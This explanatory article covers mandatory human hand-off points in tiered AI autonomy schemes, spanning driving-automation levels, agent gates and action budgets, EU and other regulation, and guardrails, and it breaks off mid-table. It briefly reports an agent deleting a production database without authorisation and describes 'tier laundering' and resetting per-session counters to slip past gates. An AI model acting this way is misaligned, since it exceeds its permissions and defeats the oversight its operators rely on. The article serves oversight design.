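# Mandatory human hand-off points for AI systems with graded autonomy tiers

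## What are autonomy tiers and hand-off points?

A hand-off is the moment when an automated system stops acting alone and passes a decision, or control of a process, to a person. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, is a document from the engineering association SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation, and it includes an example of a hand-off. A car feature does all the driving in motorway traffic jams, and the person behind the wheel need not supervise it while it runs. When the car reaches a crash scene, which the feature cannot handle, it signals the person to take over, and the person steers around the wreck.

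Systems that pay invoices, read medical scans or fly aircraft can hand over in much the same way, so the same few terms describe them all. An *autonomy tier* is a defined grade of independence that specifies what a system may do alone, what needs a person, and who must act when the system fails. A *hand-off point* is a condition, fixed in advance, at which the system must pass a decision or control to a person. The *trigger* is the measurable event that activates it. In the traffic-jam example, the tier amounts to "drives alone in slow motorway traffic, with a person ready to take over", and the trigger is the detection of an obstruction that the feature cannot pass. Slow motorway traffic is the feature's *operational design domain*, the conditions its makers designed it for. For a medical tool, the domain might be a patient group or a make of scanner.

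### From ten levels to five roles

Grading automation by level comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea into a model of both types and levels of human interaction with automation, so that a designer could ask which part of a job to automate as well as how much of it.

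SAE International issued its driving levels in January 2014. It largely adopted a scheme from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added a level for full automation.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who acts when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1, driver assistance | The driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | The driver |
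| 2, partial | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver |
| 3, conditional | The system, within its operational design domain | A person who takes over on request |
| 4, high | The system, within its operational design domain | The system |
| 5, full | The system, wherever a typical driver could manage | The system |

A level on this scale describes a division of roles. The manufacturer assigns it based on what the design intends, not on road tests. According to SAE International, a driver who stops paying attention while adaptive cruise control is running still holds the role of driver. The level applies to a feature, not to the whole car. One car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, each with its own operational design domain. Autonomy tiers in other fields also work best when they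 apply to individual functions. For example, an office assistant might file documents alone but need a person for every payment.

The scale was at first a shared vocabulary for engineers, and according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an anniversary history, it expanded over time to recognise the human roles in driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from those roles. Their subject is AI agents, software built around AI models that takes actions such as browsing websites or running code, and they grade an agent by the part it leaves to its user:

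- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no means of taking direct control.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker, such as a failed step, a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
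- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

To show that these are design choices, Feng and colleagues give one imaginary agent, with a fixed model and set of tools, the same research request at all five levels. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and the user does the searching. When the user is an approver, the agent finds the sources, skips those it cannot open, and returns to the user when an analysis tool requires an access key. They conclude that autonomy is separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task.

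That is a convincing point about design, but their proposed test for measuring autonomy fits it badly. Evaluators would first run the agent without help and rate it at the observer level if it passed the tasks. If it failed, they would add user involvement round by round until it passed. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to capability, and could give a top rating to an agent whose developers had built it to ask permission constantly.

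Organisations can use the roles to decide how closely to govern a system. Liu and colleagues map operator and collaborator agents to low risk, consultant and approver agents to medium, and observer agents to high. Autonomy is only one of their inputs, so an agent whose actions are irreversible is in the high-risk tier whatever its user's role.

### Who acts when the system cannot go on

Level numbers on the two scales are not equivalent, which often causes confusion. A car at SAE Level 4 does not need a human to take over, but an agent at the fourth of the five agent levels has an approver, and its work may stall without one.

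The line between SAE Levels 3 and 4 matters more for hand-offs than any other on either scale. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain but relies on a qualified person to take over when it cannot continue. That person need not watch the road but must be receptive, which SAE International compares to hearing a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. At Level 4 the system must be able, without human help, to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. If a Level 4 motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car parks or stops by itself.

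A feature cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4. Some Level 3 features can pull over unaided when there is a clear shoulder beside the road, but they remain at Level 3 because they still depend on a person in other places. The distinction evidently confused readers, since SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists clearer language on it first among that year's revisions.

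In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, a paper about computer systems whose code an AI rewrites, Tan (2026) argues that Level 3 and Level 4 cars differ in who is responsible for the fallback, not in how well they drive. A Level 3 car has to detect, with time to spare, that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, and Tan considers this harder than the driving itself. In his reading of the industry's history, handing control back to a human proved so awkward that Level 4 became the easier target. He therefore advises software engineers to keep a verified non-AI version of a component ready to take over, so that nothing depends on a person responding under time pressure. Tan argues by analogy and gives no figures on how drivers perform.

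The same question arises for office software, where designers ask it less often. In their approver example, Feng and colleagues describe what the agent does if the user declines to supply an access key (it changes the analysis to avoid the tool) or rejects a proposed report format (it offers others), but not what it does if the user never responds. A complete tier definition therefore has to specify what happens when the user is away, as well as the user's role.

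### What counts as a hand-off

Several other exchanges between people and machines resemble hand-offs. Designers who mistake them for hand-offs can leave a person nominally in charge but with nothing to decide.

An approval request asks a person to confirm an action the system has already chosen. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a report format and asks its user to confirm it, whereas a more consultative agent would have asked what the report needed to do. An approval request can serve as a hand-off if a rule requires the system to stop there and the person is free to choose something else entirely. A confirmation box that the user can switch off, or clicks through by habit, does not transfer the decision to the user.

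A notification gives a person information, and the system does not depend on a reply. One example is the alert a Level 4 car gives its passenger near the end of a motorway. SAE International does not call this a "request to intervene", the term for a Level 3 hand-off, because the car will stop safely even if the passenger does not react.

In an override, the person rather than the system starts the hand-off. A Level 3 car must give up control as soon as its user asks. A Level 4 car may delay. For example, if it is travelling in a tightly spaced, high-speed convoy that a human driver might not be able to handle, it can leave the convoy first. The person also starts an emergency stop, but does not take over any of the work. SAE International mentions a lever that passengers could pull in a car with no driving controls. The equivalent for agents is the observer's off-switch.

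In a hand-off, a driverless car can pass a single decision to a person and still do all the driving. Suppose the car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

### The six steps of a hand-off

A hand-off can work only if the system is open to outside control. The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) requires the system to be able to represent its state to a controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller can be another machine, so the specification's "transfer of control" is broader than a hand-off, which always ends with a person.

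The **trigger** for a hand-off varies between systems. In J3016, a Level 3 car requests help when it is about to leave its operational design domain or when something relevant to driving fails. Other systems may use a *fixed gate*, which depends on the kind of action and applies however confident the system is. For example, every payment above a certain sum might go to a manager. The trigger may also be a *guardrail*, a check separate from the system's own decision that blocks or flags an input, output or action. Some designers use an uncertainty threshold, which is only as reliable as the system's *calibration*, or how closely its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy (90% of answers given at 90% confidence should be right). Others watch for *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right answers, that makes past performance a poor guide.

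A hand-off trigger can also depend on how long a condition lasts. SAE International describes a Level 3 feature that requires visible lane lines. If the paint is faded for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by following a digital map or the vehicle ahead. It requests a takeover only if the lines stay obscured for longer.

A **request** is the system's alert to a particular person that they must act. In a car, the driver can feel some faults directly. When a tyre bursts, the car pulls to one side, and SAE International expects a Level 3 user to respond to that with or without an alert. Office software gives no such physical cue, so its request must include everything the person needs to know.

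The **response window** is the time a person has to answer before the system begins its fallback. In one of SAE's examples, a radar sensor fails and the Level 3 car keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds while the person gets ready. The system therefore has to stay competent for the whole window despite the fault. An agent waiting for a password, by contrast, can often wait until the next morning and lose only time.

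**Transfer.** ISO/IEC divides this step into engagement, in which the new controller takes over a set of "control points" such as switches or software functions, and disengagement, in which the old one releases them. If the system releases control before the person has taken it, nobody is in control, and if it does so too late, the two may work against each other. Engagement can include a confirmation to guard against a gap in control. SAE's Level 3 doesn't guarantee this protection, because the feature disengages "an appropriate time" after its request. A Level 4 feature disengages only once the car has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver is driving.

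Transferring control also has drawbacks. ISO/IEC counts the time, energy and other resources that control consumes, along with its effects on the surroundings, and holds that a transfer should ideally interrupt both sides as little as possible. It also warns that the system may have no reliable sign that the person is ready, and that the person may not understand what the system was doing. The original proposal, which the British standards body BSI posted as *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, stated that designers "should" consider the exact points where transfers should be possible, but the specification's published introduction states only that they "can".

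The *fallback* is what the system does by itself when a hand-off goes unanswered or cannot be made. (SAE also uses the word for the person's response.) It usually leads to a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can wait without adding unacceptable harm. ISO/IEC defines a safe state more strictly, as one with no unwanted consequences, and classes every uncertain state as unsafe. A car stopped on a road would probably not meet that standard, because another vehicle may still hit it, so "minimal risk" is the more accurate term.

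Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot stop safely, so they have to be *fail-operational*, able to keep performing a necessary function after a fault. A fallback must also work without outside help, because a system may become unable to receive or execute instructions, for instance after a communications failure. ISO/IEC calls such a system "out of control". For cars, regulators have written specific rules on unanswered takeover requests.

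**Return to automatic operation.** Under J3016, the driver checks that the car is ready and decides whether to re-engage the feature, which permits this only inside its operational design domain. Either the driver or the feature can therefore keep the car in manual driving. A successful return does not change the autonomy tier. *Promotion and demotion*, which move a system or one class of its actions to a higher or lower tier, need separate rules.

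### Systems that only advise

A system that only gives advice has no control to hand over, because a person makes the decision from the start. SAE International similarly leaves warning systems off its scale because they do none of the driving and do not change the driver's role. An advisory system can still do harm, since people act on what they read, so it needs hand-off points too. At these points, it withholds its advice or marks it as unreliable, and names who must decide.

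A tool that looks for tumours in scans may receive an image from a scanner outside its operational design domain. If it returns nothing, a busy doctor may take the blank for an all-clear, so the tool has to display that it has made no assessment, and why. It could instead show its advice, marked as outside the domain. This keeps a possibly useful finding in view, but the doctor may rely on it anyway, so withholding the advice is safer where a wrong suggestion would be hard to disregard. Naming the person who takes over matters because several people may open the same record, each assuming that another has dealt with it.

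The hand-off trigger is also harder to build in the advisory case. Feng and colleagues recommend operator-level agents for high-stakes expert work, partly because such agents leave judgements of preference to the user, but how an agent can reliably detect when such a judgement is needed remains on their list of open questions. A tool can read a scanner's make from the file header, but the header doesn't record whether a patient would accept a riskier operation for a better chance of recovery. A tool that ranks treatments may make that decision without anyone noticing that there was one to hand over.

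## Which decisions must go to a person however confident the system is?

A fixed gate makes a system stop before any action its designers listed in advance, even if the system cannot detect that the decision is best left to a person. An agent with a fixed gate on deletion, for example, stops before deleting a customer database, whether it is 60% or 99.9% confident that nobody needs the data.

Confidence is a poor guide in such cases because it measures how likely the system is to be right and leaves out the cost of being wrong. Suppose the agent is 99.9% confident about deleting the database, and a wrong deletion would cost €2 million. The expected loss is 0.1% of that, or €2,000. If the same agent is only 90% confident about how to format an internal note, and a mistake would cost €5, the expected loss is 50 cents. The deletion needs a person far more than the note does, even though the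 agent is more confident about the deletion.

A designer could instead compute the expected loss of each action and call a person only when it exceeds a set threshold. That calculation depends on the agent's true error rate, which is hardest to estimate for rare actions. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time rather than 0.1%, the expected loss on the database rises to €20,000. A fixed gate stops the deletion at either error rate.

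### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Published schemes mostly decide where to require a hand-off to a person by how much harm a decision could do and whether that harm can be undone. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) uses both criteria to sort AI agents' actions into four tiers.

| Tier | Kind of action | What people do | Example from finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Auto | Low stakes, reversible | Audit the logs from time to time | Reading an account balance |
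| 2, Notify | Medium stakes | Receive a notice at once, and can revoke the action | Paying a scheduled bill |
| 3, Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | Approve before the agent acts | A transfer above a threshold |
| 4, Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | Authorise jointly, or keep the action away from the agent altogether | A contract with another company |

Tier 2 contains no hand-off point, since the action goes ahead if nobody replies. The fixed gates begin at Tier 3.

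The harm an action could do does not always match how hard it is to undo. A large order that the buyer can cancel is high-stakes but reversible, while a public post under the user's name may be low-stakes but irreversible. Bahidika suggests measuring the stakes with proxies such as the money at risk, the number of third parties affected and the exposure to regulators. To judge reversibility, an organisation can ask whether an automatic rollback exists, how long it stays available, and whether outsiders can see the action.

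An action's tier also depends on its context. An email might be Tier 1 in a test environment and Tier 3 when sent from an executive's account, so Bahidika wants the organisation that runs the agent to assign the tiers and log every change. The agent must not be able to change its own gates, so changes to its oversight settings belong in Tier 4.

Assigning tiers takes more judgement than the table suggests. Bahidika notes that sending an email is irreversible, which read literally would put every email in Tier 4, yet non-critical emails are in Tier 2. Whoever assigns the tiers is weighing harm and reversibility together. That is defensible, but two organisations could apply the scheme honestly and place their gates differently.

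Reversibility also depends on how soon someone discovers the mistake. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for cybersecurity teams, describes wrong changes to a system as recoverable "once someone notices them". If a bank can recall a payment for 24 hours but reconciles its accounts weekly, it will find most wrong payments too late. It should either reconcile its accounts daily or treat its payments as irreversible when it sets its gates.

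### Why one tier for a whole system is too coarse

Zeltser describes an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The agent can read every mailbox without changing anything, but one wrong deletion may permanently remove a legitimate message. Zeltser therefore sets a separate autonomy level for each of five kinds of action: reading, writing (making changes the agent can undo), sending, spending and deleting. A security team might let the agent read mailboxes without approval and audit it afterwards, but require a person to approve each deletion.

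Suppose this agent reads 10,000 messages a day and proposes to delete 40. If a single tier covers everything it does, the team must either approve all 10,040 actions or let the 40 deletions through unchecked. Approval on that scale is expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, against 20 to 25 per cent for use of the AI model. Pan works for a vendor and the figures concern one kind of agent, but they suggest that organisations will feel pressure to drop any gate that stops routine work.

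Liu and colleagues instead give one tier to the whole agent. They score it on twelve dimensions, and a high score on any one of them puts the agent in the top tier. A multi-agent system gets the tier of its riskiest agent. This cautious rule prevents a low average from hiding one dangerous capability, and it suits decisions about the agent as a whole, such as whether outside experts should validate it. But a single tier doesn't show which of the agent's actions the security team should stop. An organisation could sensibly use both approaches, using the agent's tier to decide how closely to govern it and each action's tier to decide where to place gates.

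Gates on individual actions also need software that can enforce them. According to Zeltser, Outlook separates permission to send mail from permission to read and write it, whereas Gmail's broader permissions bundle sending with reading. A team with bundled permissions has to build its gate elsewhere, such as in a service that holds outgoing messages until a person releases them. Zeltser's matrix also assigns an accountable person and an expiry date to each workflow's permissions, so that even broad permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

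### Limits on the running total

A gate that applies to single actions can miss their combined effect. If a company requires approval only for payments above €1,000, its agent can spend €18,000 in twenty payments of €900 without anyone's approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule, because a fraudulent supplier who knows the threshold could send twenty invoices.

A series of low-tier actions can produce a high-tier result, which Bahidika calls "tier laundering". In one example, an agent reads a credentials file, typically a Tier 1 action, and then sends 25 small web requests. None of these steps would trigger a gate on its own, but together they leak the file.

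The remedy is a cumulative limit, or "action budget", on what the agent may do before it needs fresh authorisation. The limit can apply to money, time, calls to other software or the number of changes the agent makes. If the company adds a limit of €5,000 a day to its €1,000 gate, the agent can make five payments of €900 in a day. A sixth would bring the total to €5,400, so it goes to a person.

Bahidika also sketches an algorithm that combines cumulative limits with ordinary gates:

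effective tier = max(action's own tier, tier of a matching pattern, tier set by running totals)

The pattern might be "reads credentials, then sends data". If any running total passes its limit, the next action moves up to Tier 3. The highest value applies, so a harmless history can never lower the tier of a dangerous action.

Bahidika has not tested the algorithm, and there is at least one way around it. The counters run per session, so an agent can reset them by opening a new one. A company would do better to attach the counter to the bank account, and perhaps another to each supplier, so that several agents share one limit. The counter also has to include payments still in progress, or twenty simultaneous requests could each be checked against a daily total of zero. Even then, a daily limit would still allow one €900 payment a day, which comes to €27,000 over thirty days, so the company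 would also need a monthly limit.

Some harms accumulate without a convenient unit such as euros. A coding agent might take a hundred steps, none of them alarming, and finish far from what its user wanted. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, derive how many steps such an agent may take between checks. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were correct. A run of *L* steps is then entirely correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. The designer chooses a target τ for that probability, and the longest permissible run is

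*L* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the answer is 13 steps, because 0.95¹³ is about 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49.

The formula gives a spacing, but it does not prove that frequent checks work better than one check at the end. In an illustration, Li and colleagues assume that a check repairs a faulty run at least 99% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance that at least one of eight spaced checks fails is then at most 3.83%, compared with at most 0.994% for a single final check. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a later check may repair what an earlier one missed, but they indicate that the case for early checks rests mainly on actions that a later check cannot repair. Li and colleagues recommend placing checks before irreversible actions. They cite an incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database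 without authorisation during a code freeze, which a review at the end of the task would have been too late to prevent.

### Decisions that cannot wait for a person

Nuclear regulators have had to consider actions that are dangerous enough to need checking but happen too fast for a person to check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 sets out five levels for AI in commercial nuclear activities. The plan calls the levels "notional", and they have no legal force.

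- Level 0 involves no AI.
- At Level 1, AI provides guidance or automates business processes without affecting plant safety or control.
- At Level 2, AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- At Level 3, AI makes such decisions and conducts operations under human oversight.
- At Level 4, AI does so without relying on human intervention or oversight.

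Level 2 in effect sends every safety-related recommendation to a person for a decision. Level 3 requires oversight, but its definition doesn't specify when the system must hand over, how quickly the person must respond or what happens if they don't. The NRC uses the levels to indicate where its reviewers may need to look more closely, so it had less reason to specify these details. It also hasn't written separate rules for the levels. An assessment it published in October 2024 found its existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though clearer guidance might help in some areas.

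*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), sorts AI systems by their autonomy and by the significance of a failure. When a failure could seriously affect safety, the crucial difference is whether a person has time to verify the output before the plant acts on it. Engineers can verify the work of an AI that helps design a safety system, and the regulators want them to do so robustly. An AI that optimises reactor controls may act before anyone could finish checking, so the regulators require either that the AI function properly or that more robust equipment limit the damage when it fails.

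A mandatory hand-off to a person suits decisions that can wait. Conventional reactor protection systems cannot wait for a person's approval, so they act automatically when a measurement passes a fixed limit.

The three regulators also give an example that complicates the harm test. An AI analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. With less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, which also shuts down the reactor and puts extra demand on its protection systems. An organisation that sorts actions by their immediate effect would miss this, and might class the recommendation as low-stakes because a turbine seems remote from reactor safety. A reasonable precaution is to ask what would happen if the organisation accepted the same recommendation fifty times.

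### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The main human oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act is in Article 14. The current text requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. Providers may build them into the product or identify measures for the organisation that deploys it.

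The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

These powers let a person override the system, but they don't require the system to hand off a decision. The article's general duties neither oblige the system to call someone nor set a response time. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), describes mechanisms to help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The overseer therefore has to notice that something is wrong. A provider could add automatic triggers to meet the general duty, and would often be wise to.

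The stop function is also only part of a fallback. It covers what happens after a person presses the button, but not what the system does when the overseer is absent. It also assumes that the system can halt in a safe state. A system that must be fail-operational has no such state, so its designers would have to read "similar procedure" broadly, perhaps as a switch to simpler equipment that keeps the necessary function running.

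Article 14 contains one true fixed gate, which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. However confident the system is, the organisation using it may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule sets no deadline, but it has a trigger and a default of no action if either confirmation is missing. The rest of the article does not provide both.

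The two-person requirement still has gaps. Recital 73 allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption matters because a false match in those settings can lead to detention or deportation.

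None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The duties take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Legislators cited delays in technical standards and national oversight structures. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An organisation that buys a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14.

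### Data protection, employment, weapons and finance

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered some of the same decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a bank's automatic refusal of an online credit application. This right resembles a fixed gate because it depends on the kind of decision, but it has broad exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

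Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In practice, the affected person has to ask for this. Article 12 of the GDPR gives the organisation one month to report what it has done about a request, and two more for complex cases. Article 22 doesn't suspend the decision in the meantime, so a review three months later may do little for someone who has already lost a loan and the flat that depended on it.

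Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities say the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A California law from September 2026 addresses a narrower case, firing decisions made by AI alone. Any such rule has to define how much a manager must do before a dismissal no longer counts as the software's decision.

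The United States governs autonomous weapons through a policy directive rather than a statute. The Department of Defense issued the current version of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in January 2023, though Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an update as pending. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement fits every case.

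The directive is more specific about when a weapon must stop. A system has to complete its engagement within the time frame and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This rule is stricter than anything in Article 14's general duties. It sets no time limit for the operator's response, and perhaps needs none if the weapon holds fire until the operator answers. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, mines or cyberspace capabilities, so an autonomous program that attacks computer networks is outside its scope however much damage it could do.

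Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action, such as when the action is high-stakes or irreversible. These criteria are the same as Bahidika's. They identify kinds of action that should trigger human approval, but each organisation must decide which of its own actions qualify.

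In finance, Pan describes two documents from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. Its guidelines on AI risk management recommend that institutions apply controls in proportion to their exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, but proportionality alone does not establish when a bank must hand a decision to a person. The second document, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, gives more detailed guidance on authorising and recording agents' actions and escalating them for human review. Pan's own candidates for escalation are suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties. Including rejected loans is useful because a rule based only on the bank's losses would omit them.

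### Can mandatory oversight legitimise a flawed system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, citing experiments in which people often failed to correct an algorithm's mistakes. As a result, he argues, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human reviewer reassures the public and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame.

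Green would still give people a role. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. This would put the burden of proof on the institution before deployment, instead of on a clerk afterwards.

Bahidika's study offers some indirect support for Green, although Bahidika uses it to argue a different point. It covers 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, and 41 of them involved tangible harm. In 15 of those 41, the system had low autonomy, which Bahidika defines as a person individually approving each consequential action. If the coding is right, more than a third of the incidents with tangible harm got past a human approver. This is not a failure rate, because the database does not count the errors that approvers caught. The coding is also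 shaky, since one pair of raters reached a kappa of only 0.44 on autonomy (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

Bahidika emphasises the other 26 events, which involved medium or high autonomy and would have been in Tier 4, where the framework forbids the agent to act alone. This is weak evidence that the gates would have worked. The study assigned tiers according to the harm that had already occurred, so every severe event was automatically placed in Tier 4, but a designer has to choose the tier before any harm occurs. Because the study sorted incidents by severity and autonomy, it also never tested reversibility, which is half of the framework's criterion.

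Defenders of the AI Act can answer Green that it does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements. A provider with an inaccurate model should therefore fail on accuracy, regardless of who oversees it. This is a fair reading of the law, but Green's complaint is about how institutions behave, and a visible human reviewer may still make buyers and regulators less curious about the model.

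Another reply is to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance* contrasts checklists, which are simple but may prove little, with experiments that test oversight in its setting but take far more resources. Pan wants banks to gather evidence on where intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. Testing oversight in these ways concedes much of Green's argument, because it treats the value of a human check as something to demonstrate. Pan also allows that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there. Green would object to such a checkpoint because it can leave an employee answerable for decisions they rarely change.

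The question of blame has a partial legal answer. Li and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this. If courts also hold institutions liable for AI decisions on which an employee clicked "approve", institutions will find it harder to avoid blame by pointing to the reviewer.

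Green's objection is strongest against open-ended duties such as Article 14's, which an organisation might claim to satisfy by seating someone at a screen. A fixed gate is easier to audit because the logs record whether the system stopped and whether anyone answered, though not whether that person thought about the request. Bahidika warns that people tend to approve reflexively when a request arrives at a bad moment with too little context. An organisation should therefore keep its gates few and put them where the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as whether a supplier really exists. If no reviewer could judge an action in the time available, adding one will not make it safer, and it is better not to let the system take that action.

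## When should a tripped guardrail lead to a hand-off?

Nobody can list every dangerous action in advance, so fixed gates leave most of an agent's work unchecked. Guardrails can check much of the rest as it comes up. When a guardrail trips, the system can stop and call a person, or it can drop that one action and carry on. Calling a person every time works badly where dangerous actions are rare, because most alarms are then false.

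### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a fixed rule that matches an action against a list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and the developer can write rules to always allow, deny or ask the developer about particular commands. A rule is applied the same way every time, but it doesn't cover commands that nobody thought to list.

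A permission limit restricts what a system can reach, whatever it attempts. One example is a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with no network access. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hospital paperwork such as referrals to nursing facilities. Its AI agent can only propose actions. Separate software carries out the approved ones through connectors that have only the permissions each action needs.

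Trained classifiers handle cases that depend on what the user meant. Claude Code's "auto mode", launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), uses a second AI model to decide whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A list of commands could not settle this, because the same deletion would be fine if the user had asked for it.

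That flexibility makes a classifier less dependable than a rule. If a user tells Claude Code not to push code to the shared repository, the classifier blocks pushes, but it has to find that instruction in the conversation at each check. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so anyone who needs a guarantee should write a deny rule.

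A sequence monitor checks a whole run of actions to catch harm that no single step reveals. OpenAI built one in 2026 after its monitoring of single actions proved insufficient.

### What can follow a trip

The mildest response is to refuse the action and let the system continue. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Wu and colleagues separate refusal from revision with a checker that returns one of four verdicts: approve, revise, veto or escalate. The checker sends a referral that lacks a required form back to the agent to complete, but it vetoes a prohibited step and sends it to a member of staff.

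Pausing to consult a person makes sense when that person has information the guardrail lacks, such as whether a server belongs to the company. Ending the session is the most drastic response and loses unfinished work, so it fits cases where nobody can trust the run any longer.

How often guardrails trip matters a good deal in deciding whether a trip should lead to a hand-off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included at least one refusal. If every refusal had required a hand-off to the developer, about one in ten sessions would have stopped to wait for a person.

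### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A guardrail catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9 dangerous actions, misses one, and also flags about 100 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve flagged actions is dangerous.

Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a guardrail with a small error rate on harmless actions raises mostly false alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same guardrail would raise 90 real alarms and 99 false ones, and sending each to a person would be much easier to justify. A designer therefore needs an estimate of how common dangerous actions are, as well as the guardrail's error rates, before deciding what a trip should do.

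A second check can help in two ways. The company could raise an alarm only when both checks flag an action, or whenever either does. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the daily figures are roughly these:

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 100 | 1 |
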